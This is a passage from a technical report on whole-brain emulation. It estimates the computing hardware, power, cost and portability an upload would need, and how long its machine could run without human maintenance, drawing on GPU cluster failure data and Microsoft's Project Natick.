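It is usually described as running at 1/120 of real time, which is its speed when the neurons fire about 30 times a second. At that firing rate, one second of brain activity took 118.8 seconds to compute. At 15 impulses a second it took 78.8 seconds, and at 7 it took 65. Cutting the firing rate to less than a quarter didn't quite halve the time, so much of the computing time seems not to depend on the number of impulses. An emulation whose neurons fired only once a second might therefore gain less from event-driven methods than predicted in the memo.

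The run also shows how little calculation speed can matter. Each step represented a millisecond, ten times the usual length, and took about 65 milliseconds at the lowest firing rate, so a simulated second took about 65 seconds. On a rough count, each GPU could have finished its arithmetic for that simulated second in less than a second at only one trillion FLOP/s. Nearly all of the 65 seconds must have been spent on other things. Lu and colleagues name memory access and traffic between chips as the main difficulties. They reduced the heaviest traffic between chips by up to about half by choosing which neurons to put on which GPU.

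The simulation represents a particular person, but not down to individual synapses. The team based it on brain scans of the paper's senior scientist and adjusted the synapses' strengths until the simulated blood-flow signals resembled the real ones. The correlation was 0.93 for a brain at rest and averaged 0.53 across the brain during a picture-rating task. The scans show cubes of tissue containing millions of neurons, and the program drew the individual strengths at random from distributions fitted to those cubes.

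The model leaves out learning, the delay before an impulse reaches the next neuron, and most kinds of ion channel and receptor. Its cortical neurons receive 1,000 inputs on average, though Lu and colleagues accept that a real neuron may have 10,000. The averages they give for each part of the brain imply about 24 trillion connections, half the stated total, perhaps because each connection acts through two types of receptor and was counted twice. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the same platform, puts the brain's total at a thousand trillion synapses, about 20 times the model's stated total.

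According to Golosio and colleagues, the Fudan software doesn't store information about individual synapses. The amount of memory supports this, because 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes each have less than five bytes per synapse. The missing synapse data is the most important omission for an upload, which would need it because the strengths of individual synapses are much of what makes an upload a particular person.

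Golosio and colleagues do store every synapse, so their largest run is smaller. It had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, about 1.5% of the human total, on 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. The neurons were simple points connected at random. A smaller, more realistic model gives a better idea of the speed. It covers 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, and ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs.

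The same team expects to simulate a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that the team had already shown such a network could run there, but the 2025 paper contains only an extrapolation. To estimate the memory large machines would need, the team had four GPUs on Leonardo each build their share of a huge network without building the rest. This tests whether the network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run, because no impulses were sent through it. The cortex also contains only about a fifth of the brain's neurons.

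The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has run the most detailed of these large models, a mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model's nine million neurons are biophysical, which means they simulate a cell's internal electrical workings, as the 2025 report's Hodgkin-Huxley neurons do. The model leaves out everything below the cortex, but the team says it is moving on to the entire mouse brain, according to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*.

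Researchers often compare the speed of their simulators by running a model of a small patch of cortex. *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of that work, notes that the patch is too small to use the thousands of GPUs in a modern data centre. Fast results on it are therefore weak evidence of how fast an upload would run, since an upload would depend on thousands of chips exchanging impulses.

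An upload would also need a different way to start up. Golosio and colleagues build their networks quickly because the connections are random. Two chips given the same starting number generate the same list of connections, so neither has to send the list to the other. A person's wiring can't be generated this way, so the machine would have to load it from storage, synapse by synapse. The team lists efficient loading of real wiring maps as future work, along with making and removing synapses during a run across several GPUs, which an upload might need in order to keep learning.

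## Size, power and cost of the machine, and whether it could become portable

By the central estimate, an event-driven emulation would need 20,000 H100s, which would fill a building, though not an especially large one. Nvidia sells the chips in servers of eight, so the emulation would need 2,500 servers. According to Nvidia, each server is 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep, weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts.

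### Racks, floor space and megawatts

In its data-centre design guide, NVIDIA (2023) recommends four servers to a rack, which then weighs 680 kilograms. The servers would therefore fill 625 racks weighing 425 tonnes in total. Every 32 servers also need two racks of network switches, storage and management computers, which brings the total to about 780 racks. Each rack takes up 0.8 by 1.2 metres of floor, so together they cover about 750 square metres. Aisles might double or triple that area, to between a fifth and a third of a football pitch.

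The guide also gives the peak power of every component in a cluster of 1,016 chips. The total is 1.44 megawatts, or 1.42 kilowatts per chip, and the servers account for 90% of it. At that rate, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts. If cooling and electrical losses add another 10% to 30%, the building needs 31 to 37 megawatts. Based on the guide's minimum airflow, it also needs 2,100 cubic metres of air every second, which is nearly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

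An emulation might draw less than these peaks, because its chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. NVIDIA's *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon-footprint document, gives 5.6 kilowatts as the typical draw of a bare eight-chip board. At that rate the boards would need about 14 megawatts, and the fans, ordinary processors, network and cooling would use more. For the whole building, 25 to 35 megawatts seems a fair estimate.

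A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the same electricity would supply more than a million brains. But the largest AI data centres now running draw roughly a gigawatt, enough for 30 or 40 uploads of this kind.

### The same upload on a 2026 rack

Nvidia's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is much denser. According to Nvidia, it has 72 Rubin chips and 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. The central version of the brain model occupies 2 petabytes, so it would fill 97 racks, or about 7,000 chips. Each Rubin chip does 130 trillion ordinary calculations a second, about twice as many as an H100. If Rubin chips, like the H100, are twice as fast at half precision, 7,000 of them could run the model in real time. Otherwise they would run it at about 70% of human speed.

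GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the rack's dimensions as 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres. The 97 racks would cover 70 square metres of floor, compared with 600 for the H100 server racks. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a standard unit with 12 management racks for every 8 computing racks, which implies about 145 more supporting racks for the upload.

A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), according to the industry website Hashrate Index, so the computing racks would weigh 176 tonnes in total. The rack figure looks plausible, because HPE lists a rack of the previous generation, with up to 136 chips, at 1.9 tonnes.

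The power draw is less certain because Nvidia publishes no figure for the rack, according to Spheron, a cloud company. Hashrate Index gives 190 to 230 kilowatts per rack, depending on the operating mode. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* provides some independent support for the higher number, since it describes cooling sized for 227 kilowatts per rack. It also allows 5 megawatts for each unit of 1,152 chips. The upload would need about six such units, or 30 megawatts.

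Nvidia describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. At that ratio, the upload would need only 17.5 megawatts. That looks optimistic, because even at 190 kilowatts each, 97 racks would draw about 18.4 megawatts before any cooling. An estimate of 20 to 30 megawatts is safer.

The machine has shrunk a great deal in three years, but its power use has fallen much less. The fair comparison is with 25,000 H100s, because 20,000 hold slightly less than 2 petabytes. The 25,000 would need about 40 to 45 megawatts. Much of the shrinkage came from packing chips more tightly and cooling them with liquid, which doesn't reduce the electricity each chip uses.

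Chips have also improved less in the ways an upload needs than in others. An H100 server does about 52 trillion ordinary calculations per second for each kilowatt, while a Vera Rubin rack does slightly less, 41 to 49 trillion, based on Hashrate Index's figures. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Rubin does the low-precision arithmetic AI companies want about 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell system, but has the same fast-memory capacity as the previous version.

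An upload might use less power on an older rack. HPE lists an earlier 72-chip rack at 132 kilowatts. If that rack has Blackwell Ultra chips, as seems likely, it holds as much fast memory as a Vera Rubin rack, and 97 racks would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling. The upload would probably run somewhat below human speed, because each chip does fewer ordinary calculations per second.

### From a cupboard to more energy than humanity uses

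The table converts the main estimates of what an upload needs into numbers of H100 chips, assuming each chip draws 1.42 kilowatts and costs $2 an hour. The power figures exclude cooling.

| What the machine runs | H100s | Racks | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient program, 10^15 FLOP/s | 16 | 1 | 20 kilowatts | $32 |
| Event-driven, weakest synapses deleted | 20,000 | 780 | 28 megawatts | $40,000 |
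| Event-driven, every synapse kept | 50,000 | 2,000 | 71 megawatts | $100,000 |
| Clock-driven | 900,000 to 9 million | 35,000 to 350,000 | 1.3 to 13 gigawatts | $1.8 to $18 million |
| Event-driven, with 200 substances stored for each synapse | 1.8 million | 70,000 | 2.6 gigawatts | $3.6 million |
| Chemical concentrations throughout the brain, 10^25 FLOP/s | 150 billion | 6 billion | 210 terawatts | $300 billion |

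The cheapest machine in the table consists of two servers, which would fill half a rack. It would be sufficient only if somebody had found or distilled a program that matches the brain's abilities with the 10^15 FLOP/s Carlsmith estimates, and if that program fit in the servers' 1.3 terabytes of fast memory. The memory condition is hard to meet. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of neuron populations needs the same amount of computation, but its 50 terabytes of data would take up 78 H100 servers or three Vera Rubin racks.

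The efficient program could need even less hardware if it worked by multiplying full grids of numbers, as language models do. A single H100 could then provide 10^15 FLOP/s. One chip's share of the bare board weighs 3 kilograms and typically draws 700 watts. However, the program would have to fit in the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, and it is doubtful whether a program that small would still be the same person.

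At the other end, tracking chemical concentrations throughout the brain would take about ten times as much power as humanity now gets from all sources. Following single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate, which would require the output of about half a million suns. Nobody could build an upload that required that much detail, so the question of whether it could move wouldn't arise.

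Whether an upload is portable therefore depends mostly on how much of the brain it must model. Replacing H100s with the latest rack roughly halves power consumption at best. Replacing the event-driven model with the efficient program cuts it more than a thousandfold, and storing the chemistry of every synapse raises it about ninetyfold.

### Is $2 per chip-hour a fair price?

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour. An hour of the upload's work at human speed on 20,000 chips costs $40,000, or 200 times as much. If the same machine ran the upload at twice human speed, the ratio would fall to 100. At five times human speed it would fall to 40, but memory and calculation limits make that speed less realistic.

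Cloud companies mostly charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H100 in 2025, so $2 is at the low end. It is also close to the cost of owning one. In *GTC 2026 recap*, Lockwood (2026) cites an analysis in which the value of a chip's computing falls by 70% to 80% in two years. If a chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, a 75% fall over two years costs the owner $1.71 an hour. Electricity adds about 17 cents at $100 per megawatt-hour, the price Lockwood reports as an estimate for Microsoft. The total is $1.88 an hour before staff, buildings or profit.

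Old chips would be cheaper. If a patron bought two-year-old chips of the same kind for $10,000 each, and they lost another 75% of their value over the next two years, each chip would cost about 60 cents an hour, or $12,000 an hour for the upload.

Newer chips may be much more expensive, because AI companies compete for them. Lockwood considers claims that a gigawatt of AI chips could bring in $30 billion or even $150 billion a year, and doubts that such revenue would last. While it lasted, the owner of a 25-megawatt Vera Rubin machine could earn $86,000 an hour at the lower figure by renting it to someone else, and an upload's sponsor would have to match that.

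The AI companies would get far more desk work from the same hardware by running language models. If a leading model needs 8 to 16 chips, 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of it at once. The model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while the upload would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, so almost nobody would hire the upload for ordinary work.

Even if its chips were free, the upload couldn't earn enough to pay for its electricity. At $100 per megawatt-hour, the 31 to 37 megawatts for the H100 building would cost $3,100 to $3,700 an hour, at least 15 times what the professional earns. An upload working at human speed for $200 an hour would have to draw less than 2 megawatts to cover its electricity, even if it worked around the clock and bought nothing else.

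### A ship, a container and a walking robot

A large ship could already carry the 20,000-chip machine across an ocean while it was running, so even hardware of that size wouldn't strictly make an upload immobile. The generators on the largest cruise ships produce close to 100 megawatts, and a few hundred tonnes of racks would hardly affect such a vessel. Someone would still have to supply the fuel, since diesel engines generating 25 megawatts burn about 115 tonnes a day.

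Trucks could also move it in pieces. A standard 40-foot shipping container carries about 27 tonnes, or 15 Vera Rubin racks, so the computing racks would fill seven containers. The management racks, pumps and coolers would fill perhaps another ten or twenty. The containers would need a 25-megawatt power supply at each end, so the upload would have to stop running during the journey.

A more useful threshold would be a single container that carried its own generator. Half the container could hold a generator of about 1 megawatt and some fuel, which leaves around 12 tonnes for the computer and its cooling. The upload's hardware would draw 25 megawatts and weigh 176 tonnes, so its power would have to fall 25-fold and its weight 15-fold. If the container could plug into the grid, its electricity would cost $100 an hour, so the upload could also keep it running on a wage of $200 an hour.

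Putting the upload's computer inside a walking robot is far more demanding than having the upload control the robot from a distance, which needs only a connection. A person-sized robot might spare 20 kilograms and 500 watts for the computer. To fit those limits, the computer's power use would have to fall 50,000-fold and its weight 9,000-fold. It would still use 25 times as much power as a brain, and a 2-kilowatt-hour battery would run it for four hours if the legs used no power.

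Hardware size is already much less of a problem for emulating small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can simulate an entire nervous system on the scale of an insect's. If somebody had an accurate model of a fly, a small robot might be able to carry the computer running it.

The date at which the event-driven machine reaches each threshold depends on how quickly memory per kilowatt improves, because memory capacity limits the machine's size. The H100 server holds 63 gigabytes per kilowatt. HPE's earlier 72-chip rack holds 157 with Blackwell Ultra chips, which implies a doubling time of under two years. The newest rack, the Vera Rubin, holds only 90 to 109, which implies a doubling time of four to six years since the H100. The table assumes doubling times of two and five years, starting from 25 megawatts in 2026.

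| Where the computer fits | Power available | Reduction needed | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | tens of megawatts | none | now | now |
| Container with its own generator | 1 megawatt | 25-fold | 2035 | 2049 |
| Walking robot | 500 watts | 50,000-fold | 2057 | 2104 |
| Human head | 20 watts | 1.25 million-fold | 2067 | 2127 |

These dates assume that ordinary arithmetic becomes more efficient at the same rate as memory, but it hasn't been. At Vera Rubin's efficiency, the event-driven calculation alone takes about 15 megawatts, even at half precision, so more efficient memory would never be enough to make the upload fit in a container. Somebody would also have to design chips for brain models or simplify the neurons.

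Power use should delay a portable upload longer than weight. Memory per kilogram tripled between the H100 rack and the Vera Rubin rack, doubling about every two years. If that continued, the computer would be light enough for a walking robot in the early 2050s, before either trend in the table had cut its power use enough.

The dates all depend on the level of detail an upload needs. If it needs a thousand times more memory and computation than the central estimate, each threshold will be reached 20 to 50 years later. If it needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, the container threshold has already been reached. Keeping every synapse takes about two and a half times as much hardware, which delays each date by only about three to seven years.

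The Allen Institute expects a human emulation in a few decades. If it comes after about 2050, and the central estimate and the slower trend both hold, the first upload could run in a container. There might then never be an upload that needs a data centre. Such an upload is more likely if the brain data is available early, hardware progress stalls, or the first emulations need much more detail.

### Brain-like machines

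Engineers have tried to get closer to the brain's efficiency by building computers organised more like brains, an approach called neuromorphic computing. In a typical design, each small core stores the data for its own neurons and synapses beside the circuits that use it, which saves much of the energy otherwise spent fetching synapse data from distant memory. The hardware is also event-driven, meaning that a core does little until an impulse arrives.

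Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is among the largest neuromorphic computers. It holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. In 2025 Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and uses about 2 kilowatts. SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, uses many small general-purpose processors instead of fixed neuron circuits. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories in the United States installed a SpiNNaker 2 system that can simulate about 175 million neurons.

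Matching the human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take 1,300 Hala Points, which would occupy very roughly 130 cubic metres and draw 3.5 megawatts. Using Darwin Monkey machines instead would take almost the same power. Matching only the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 75 Hala Points and about 200 kilowatts, well within the limit for a container. Matching the synapses takes more machines because Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has about 2,000.

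That is still several times lower than the 20 to 30 megawatts for Vera Rubin, but most of the advantage comes from using a simpler model. Intel describes Hala Point's performance in terms of 8-bit synapses, whose strength is stored in one byte. The event-driven emulation needs about 20 bytes per synapse, because it must also record each synapse's recent history and learning. If memory limits the number of synapses on a neuromorphic chip, storing 20 bytes for each would raise the power from 3.5 megawatts to around 70.

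GPUs would benefit from the same simplification. Nine Vera Rubin racks, which together draw about 2 megawatts, have enough fast memory to store 170 trillion synapse strengths at one byte each, though they would need more memory to record which neurons each synapse connects. So the published capacities are weak evidence that neuromorphic hardware could run an upload on less power than ordinary chips.

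None of these machines emulates a brain. Their capacities are the number of simple artificial neurons they can hold, whatever network they run. None runs the wiring of a particular person's brain, and most of their neurons are far simpler than the five-compartment cells in the 2025 model. Simple spiking neurons might be enough, but experiments on small animals would have to show that first, because the size of the machines is not evidence for it.

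### The brain as proof that a small machine is possible

Supporters of portable uploads can point to the human brain, which occupies a little over a litre, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses 20 watts. Its existence shows that physics allows something that small to compute whatever a brain computes. If engineers' hardware is a million times less efficient, they would need to improve it a great deal, but no law of nature prevents them from doing so.

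Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that this efficiency may not carry over to any other material. She asks whether anyone could feasibly build a computer that does what a brain does, rather than the usual question of whether a computer could do so in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description of it accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material.

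She argues that today's artificial neural networks meet only the feasibility condition, because they leave out chemical signals and so reproduce only some of what a brain area does. A description that followed every relevant molecule might be rich enough, but running it would take far too much computing power. The brain might implement some formal system that another machine could copy, but she sees little point in that if the copy "would take a data centre the size of Asia".

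She explains the link between efficiency and material with a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, it sends one bit, and almost any object with two positions could replace it. If every angle means something different, the arm sends much more, but the code then depends on how that arm moves, so it is harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. A digital computer works like the two-position arm. It uses little of what its material can do, which makes it precise and easy to reprogram but wasteful.

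Chirimuuta argues that evolution selected against waste because neurons take a lot of resources to build and run. It reused chemical pathways that cells already had. Much of the brain's signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, and the brain saves nerve impulses, which use more, for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Neuromorphic computers imitate the impulses and omit the chemistry, so on this account they copy the part of the system that uses more energy. She concludes that a machine with the brain's abilities and efficiency would probably need something like living tissue.

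The argument is a good reason to doubt that silicon will match the brain's 20 watts, but it doesn't show that an upload would need all the brain's chemistry. Evolution may have used thousands of molecular details to make the brain energy-efficient, and a program could reproduce the effect of many of them with a single number. Chirimuuta accepts that it is an open question how much a model can leave out. She cites a 2018 model of the cortex by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, in which a highly simplified version performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one.

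Evolution was also limited to materials that cells can make. These do not include metal wires, which carry signals millions of times faster than nerve fibres do. So even if the brain is close to the best that living cells can do, other materials may allow something much better.

A portable computer doesn't need to be as efficient as the brain. A computer in a container could use 50,000 times as much power as a brain, so an upload could travel by truck even if Chirimuuta is right about 20 watts. Her argument matters much more for a walking robot, which could use only 25 times as much power as a brain.

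If she is right, making an emulation smaller may also make it harder to copy. Hanson's uploads can multiply and travel as data because their software runs equally well on any suitable computer. A mind that saved energy by using the particular chemistry of its hardware could walk around on 20 watts, but moving it to another machine or backing it up would be hard, because copying it would mean growing matching hardware and reproducing its physical state.

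## How long the machine would run without human maintenance

If people stopped entering the building that housed an upload's machine, but power stations, fuel deliveries and chip factories carried on as usual, the machine could keep running for months or years with enough spare parts. If people stopped doing any work for the upload anywhere, the machine would probably stop within days unless it had its own source of power.

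### What stops it first

The times in this table are rough, and they assume a large data centre with ordinary backup equipment.

| What the machine loses | What happens | When the upload stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chips slow down, then switch themselves off | Within minutes |
| Links between chips | Impulses no longer reach part of the brain | At once, until software finds another route |
| Grid electricity | Batteries take over for a few minutes, then diesel generators | After a day or two, when the fuel runs out |
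| Replacement parts | Software brings in spares until none are left | After weeks to years |
| New chips | The owner uses up stocks and buys old chips | After years or decades |
| Outside network connection | The upload keeps thinking but can't reach anyone | It doesn't |

Cooling is the most urgent need. The H100 servers and their racks weigh 425 tonnes and draw about 25 megawatts, so if all the heat stayed in the metal, they would warm by six or seven degrees Celsius a minute. The chips would heat up much faster. The pumps and fans therefore need backup power as much as the chips do.

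Running the machine on diesel would take 115 tonnes a day, so a two-day reserve would be 230 tonnes. A year's reserve would be 42,000 tonnes, roughly the cargo of a mid-sized tanker.

### How often large clusters break

Training a large language model is reasonably comparable to running a brain emulation, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results and one failed chip can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times over 54 days. Of those stops, 47 were for planned maintenance or deliberate changes, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

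Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected stops, faults in the GPUs' fast memory caused 72, software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and people had to do significant manual work only three times.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. That is about 40% lower than the Llama 3 rate, which works out at 3.8 with eight GPUs to a server. Faulty GPU circuits had been the leading cause, but their share of interruptions fell to 7% after engineers fixed particular faults and isolated malfunctioning chips. Fast memory became the leading cause, at 23%.

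At the later rate, an upload running on 20,000 H100s (2,500 servers) would be interrupted about once every four hours. Interruptions might be more frequent, because Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate implied by the smaller job. For the upload, that would mean one every 90 minutes. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first link failure in under half an hour.

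Some faults slow the machine without stopping it. *MCCL* also cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Since an emulation's chips have to stay synchronized, one slow link could slow the whole emulation. The outside world would then seem to speed up from the emulation's perspective.

### Faults that software can fix and faults that need hands

In both Meta jobs, "automation" often meant that software found the faulty server, took it out of the job and restarted the job on other hardware. A technician still had to repair the server, so Meta's three cases of manual work in 54 days are weak evidence that a machine can look after itself. The figures do show that technicians needn't make the repairs quickly.

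Many faults can be cleared without anyone touching the hardware. Salpekar and colleagues found that rebooting the server usually cleared operating system crashes. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of 1,168 GPUs over two and a half years, reports that a reboot is also the fix when a GPU's built-in control processor fails. Recent GPUs can also replace a bad row of memory with a spare. But something has to trigger these fixes. In one case in the field study, a memory error persisted for 17 days because there was no monitoring system to prompt a reset.

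*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of maintenance tickets at a ByteDance cluster with more than 1,000 GPUs were for software, 41% for hardware, and 13% for the building and its environment. In principle, the software problems could be fixed without anyone touching the machines. The other tickets included dead parts and cooling trouble, which software can only work around.

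Software has become good at identifying the server that caused a failure. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, and their diagnostic tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. Sun and colleagues tried to predict faults. When their system caught one, it typically did so 17 to 36 hours ahead, long enough to move part of an emulation to another chip. For overheating, the fault it predicted best, it caught 80% of cases, and 37% of its alarms were false. For one kind of power fault, 78% of the alarms were false.

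Silent data corruption is harder to handle because a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, and the job continues with bad data. In the later Meta job, people traced 37 interruptions of this and related kinds to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. An unattended upload would need software that could trace such faults.

The emulation would also need software that returns healthy machines to service after they have been removed. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines when it can't quickly tell which one is at fault. The job restarts sooner, but some of the removed machines are healthy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, also cautions that not every excluded machine is broken. Without people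 to test and return these machines, the emulation could run out of spares while many working machines sat idle.

### A simple attrition model

Suppose an emulation needs N chips and its owner installs a fraction s more as spares. If chips fail at random and independently of one another, their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, as Lockwood explains. With a yearly failure rate f, the number still working after t years is

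N(1 + s)e^(−ft).

The machine runs short when this falls to N, which happens at

t = ln(1 + s)/f.

The 220 GPU and memory faults in the Llama 3 job amount to a failure rate of 9% of the chips per year, so spares equal to 10% of the chips would last about a year. In the later Meta job, the same two causes produced 30% of interruptions, which works out to a failure rate of 3.2% per year, and the same share of spares would last three years.

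Both figures assume that when one chip fails, the other seven in its server stay in use. Cluster software usually takes the whole server out of use, which multiplies the loss by eight.

| Source of the rate | Lost per fault | Yearly rate | 10% spares | 50% spares | 100% spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later Meta job | One chip | 3.2% | 3 years | 13 years | 22 years |
| Llama 3 | One chip | 9% | 1 year | 4.5 years | 8 years |
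| Later Meta job | Whole server | 25% | 4.5 months | 19 months | 2.7 years |
| Llama 3 | Whole server | 73% | 7 weeks | 7 months | 11 months |

Some independent evidence supports the last two rows, which look high. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware fails each month and that many of the failures have to be repaired by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, they come to 24% to 60% a year.

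Existing projects keep fewer spares than in any column of the table. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training an openly published language model on 480 GPUs, describes four spare servers for every 60 in use, or about 7%. Hardware problems arose almost every week, but the spares were enough because people repaired the broken servers.

The model overestimates losses because it counts every fault as permanent. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a set of anonymous notes, assumes that about half of GPU faults require a new part and settles on a rate of 4% a year. That is a guess, but it seems to be the right sort of correction. Spares would also last longer, for s/f years, if the owner left them switched off and they didn't age in storage. At 9% a year, 100% spares would then last 11 years instead of 8.

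In other respects the model is too optimistic. It covers only the GPU and its memory, although other causes produced 70% of the interruptions in the later Meta job. It assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. It also assumes that chips fail independently, but a broken pump could shut down a whole rack of 72 chips, and machines differ in quality. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that have failed before are more likely to fail again, even after repair.

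The upload would keep running at first after the machine ran out of spares. At a failure rate of 3.2% a year, the machine would lose a few hundred chips in the first year after that. To compensate, the software could move some synapses to slower memory, delete weak ones, or run the upload more slowly. If chips failed only individually, this might keep the upload running for years, though the upload would lose some speed or some of its memories.

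### What a saved state does for an upload

Training jobs survive frequent faults because they regularly save their state, meaning all the numbers needed to resume from that point. Wan and colleagues save the state at every training step, with less than 0.9% overhead, by spreading backup copies among other machines in the cluster. Their system kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs doing useful work up to 97% of the time.

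An upload's saved state would contain the condition of every neuron and synapse. Over a fast link, each chip could copy its memory to another server in about two seconds, or perhaps five if the link was also carrying impulses. Saving more often wastes time on copying, and saving less often loses more when a fault strikes. If a save takes δ seconds and faults arrive every M seconds on average, the fraction of time lost with a save every T seconds is about

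δ/T + T/(2M),

which is lowest when T = √(2δM). With a five-second save and a fault every four hours, the best interval is about six minutes. The average fault then destroys three minutes of experience.

Restarting takes longer. Salpekar and colleagues measured restart times of up to 10 minutes for a job on nearly 100,000 GPUs. If an upload also took 10 minutes to restart, a fault would be more like a short blackout than a death. The upload would lose 4% of its time to restarts and nearly 3% to saving and repeated work, so it would be running about 93% of the time.

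Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall to three minutes with a method that an upload couldn't easily use. A training job runs many copies of the same model on different data, so the others can continue while one restarts, but an upload has only one copy of each neuron. Its owner could run the upload on two machines in step, which would double the cost but also help catch silent corruption, because any difference between the two would reveal an error.

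The lost minutes could matter even if the blackout did no other harm. In three minutes an upload might send an angry email or agree to a contract, and after the restart it would not remember doing so. One remedy is to record every signal that reaches the upload from outside. If the program gives exactly the same result each time it runs, restarting from the last save and replaying the signals received since then would recreate the missing experience. Meta's engineers have made single servers give repeatable results so that they could find faulty ones, but they had to turn off some methods that make the chips faster.

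Silent corruption is the worst threat to a saved state, because the save may contain the damage. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs, cites six interruptions from silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. In one case described by Salpekar and colleagues, 32 adjacent numbers out of two trillion became enormous. A change that large might quickly cause something like a seizure, but a subtle change to the synapses that hold a childhood memory might go unnoticed for months. To undo the damage, the operators would need a save from before the error, and restoring the whole upload from that save would erase everything it had experienced since.

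Saved copies of an upload, kept in several cities, would protect it against fire, flood and worn-out chips. The upload could outlast any particular machine, as long as a person or an automatic system eventually loaded a copy onto another one.

### Servers under the sea

The best evidence on unattended computers comes from Microsoft's Project Natick. Route Fifty's *The surprising benefits of underwater data centers* (2020) describes it as a test of "lights-out" data centres, which operate with nobody inside. In June 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed steel cylinder containing 864 standard servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, at a depth of 36 metres. It pulled them up two years later.

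Nobody could repair the underwater servers during that time, yet they failed less often than servers with technicians nearby. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center*, 0.7% of the underwater servers failed, compared with 5.9% of a control group on land. Only about six failed underwater, so the exact ratio of eight to one is uncertain, but the underwater servers do seem to have been more reliable.

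Microsoft mainly credits the steady temperature of the sea and the nitrogen that filled the cylinder in place of air. The absence of people may also have helped, because maintenance can itself cause failures. GeekWire reports that the team listed knocks from people replacing parts among the causes of failure on land, along with oxygen, humidity and changing temperatures.

According to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft*, Natick's manager, Ben Cutler, calculated how many servers the company could lose and still match the economics of a data centre on land. The actual losses were well below that number. An upload's owner could plan for server failures in the same way.

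Natick's result doesn't transfer directly to an upload, because its servers were ordinary cloud machines. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on interruptions in AI training, cites a finding that GPU servers fail orders of magnitude more often. If sealing GPU servers also cut their failures by a factor of eight, the Llama 3 rate for whole servers would fall from 73% to 9% a year, and 10% spares would last a year instead of seven weeks. Nobody has published such a test. Natick also ran for only two years, used power from shore, and has ended.

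### Robots in the data centre

Robots could help repair the faults that spares can cover only temporarily. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, define a self-maintaining system as one in which software directs robots to make repairs. They have built basic robots that clean and reseat the optical connectors on network cables and replace the cables. They describe four stages of automation, similar to the levels for self-driving cars, and say that running an entire data centre this way is "many years away".

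Meta began testing maintenance robots at sites in Iowa and Ohio in 2026. According to Techstrong IT, some already move racks and track stock, while Meta is still testing others on plugging in network cables, restarting servers and reseating parts. The robots still being tested need human supervision and can be slower than technicians. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes one simple model as a finger that presses a computer's power button. It also reports one worker's fear that robots could replace 80% of technicians.

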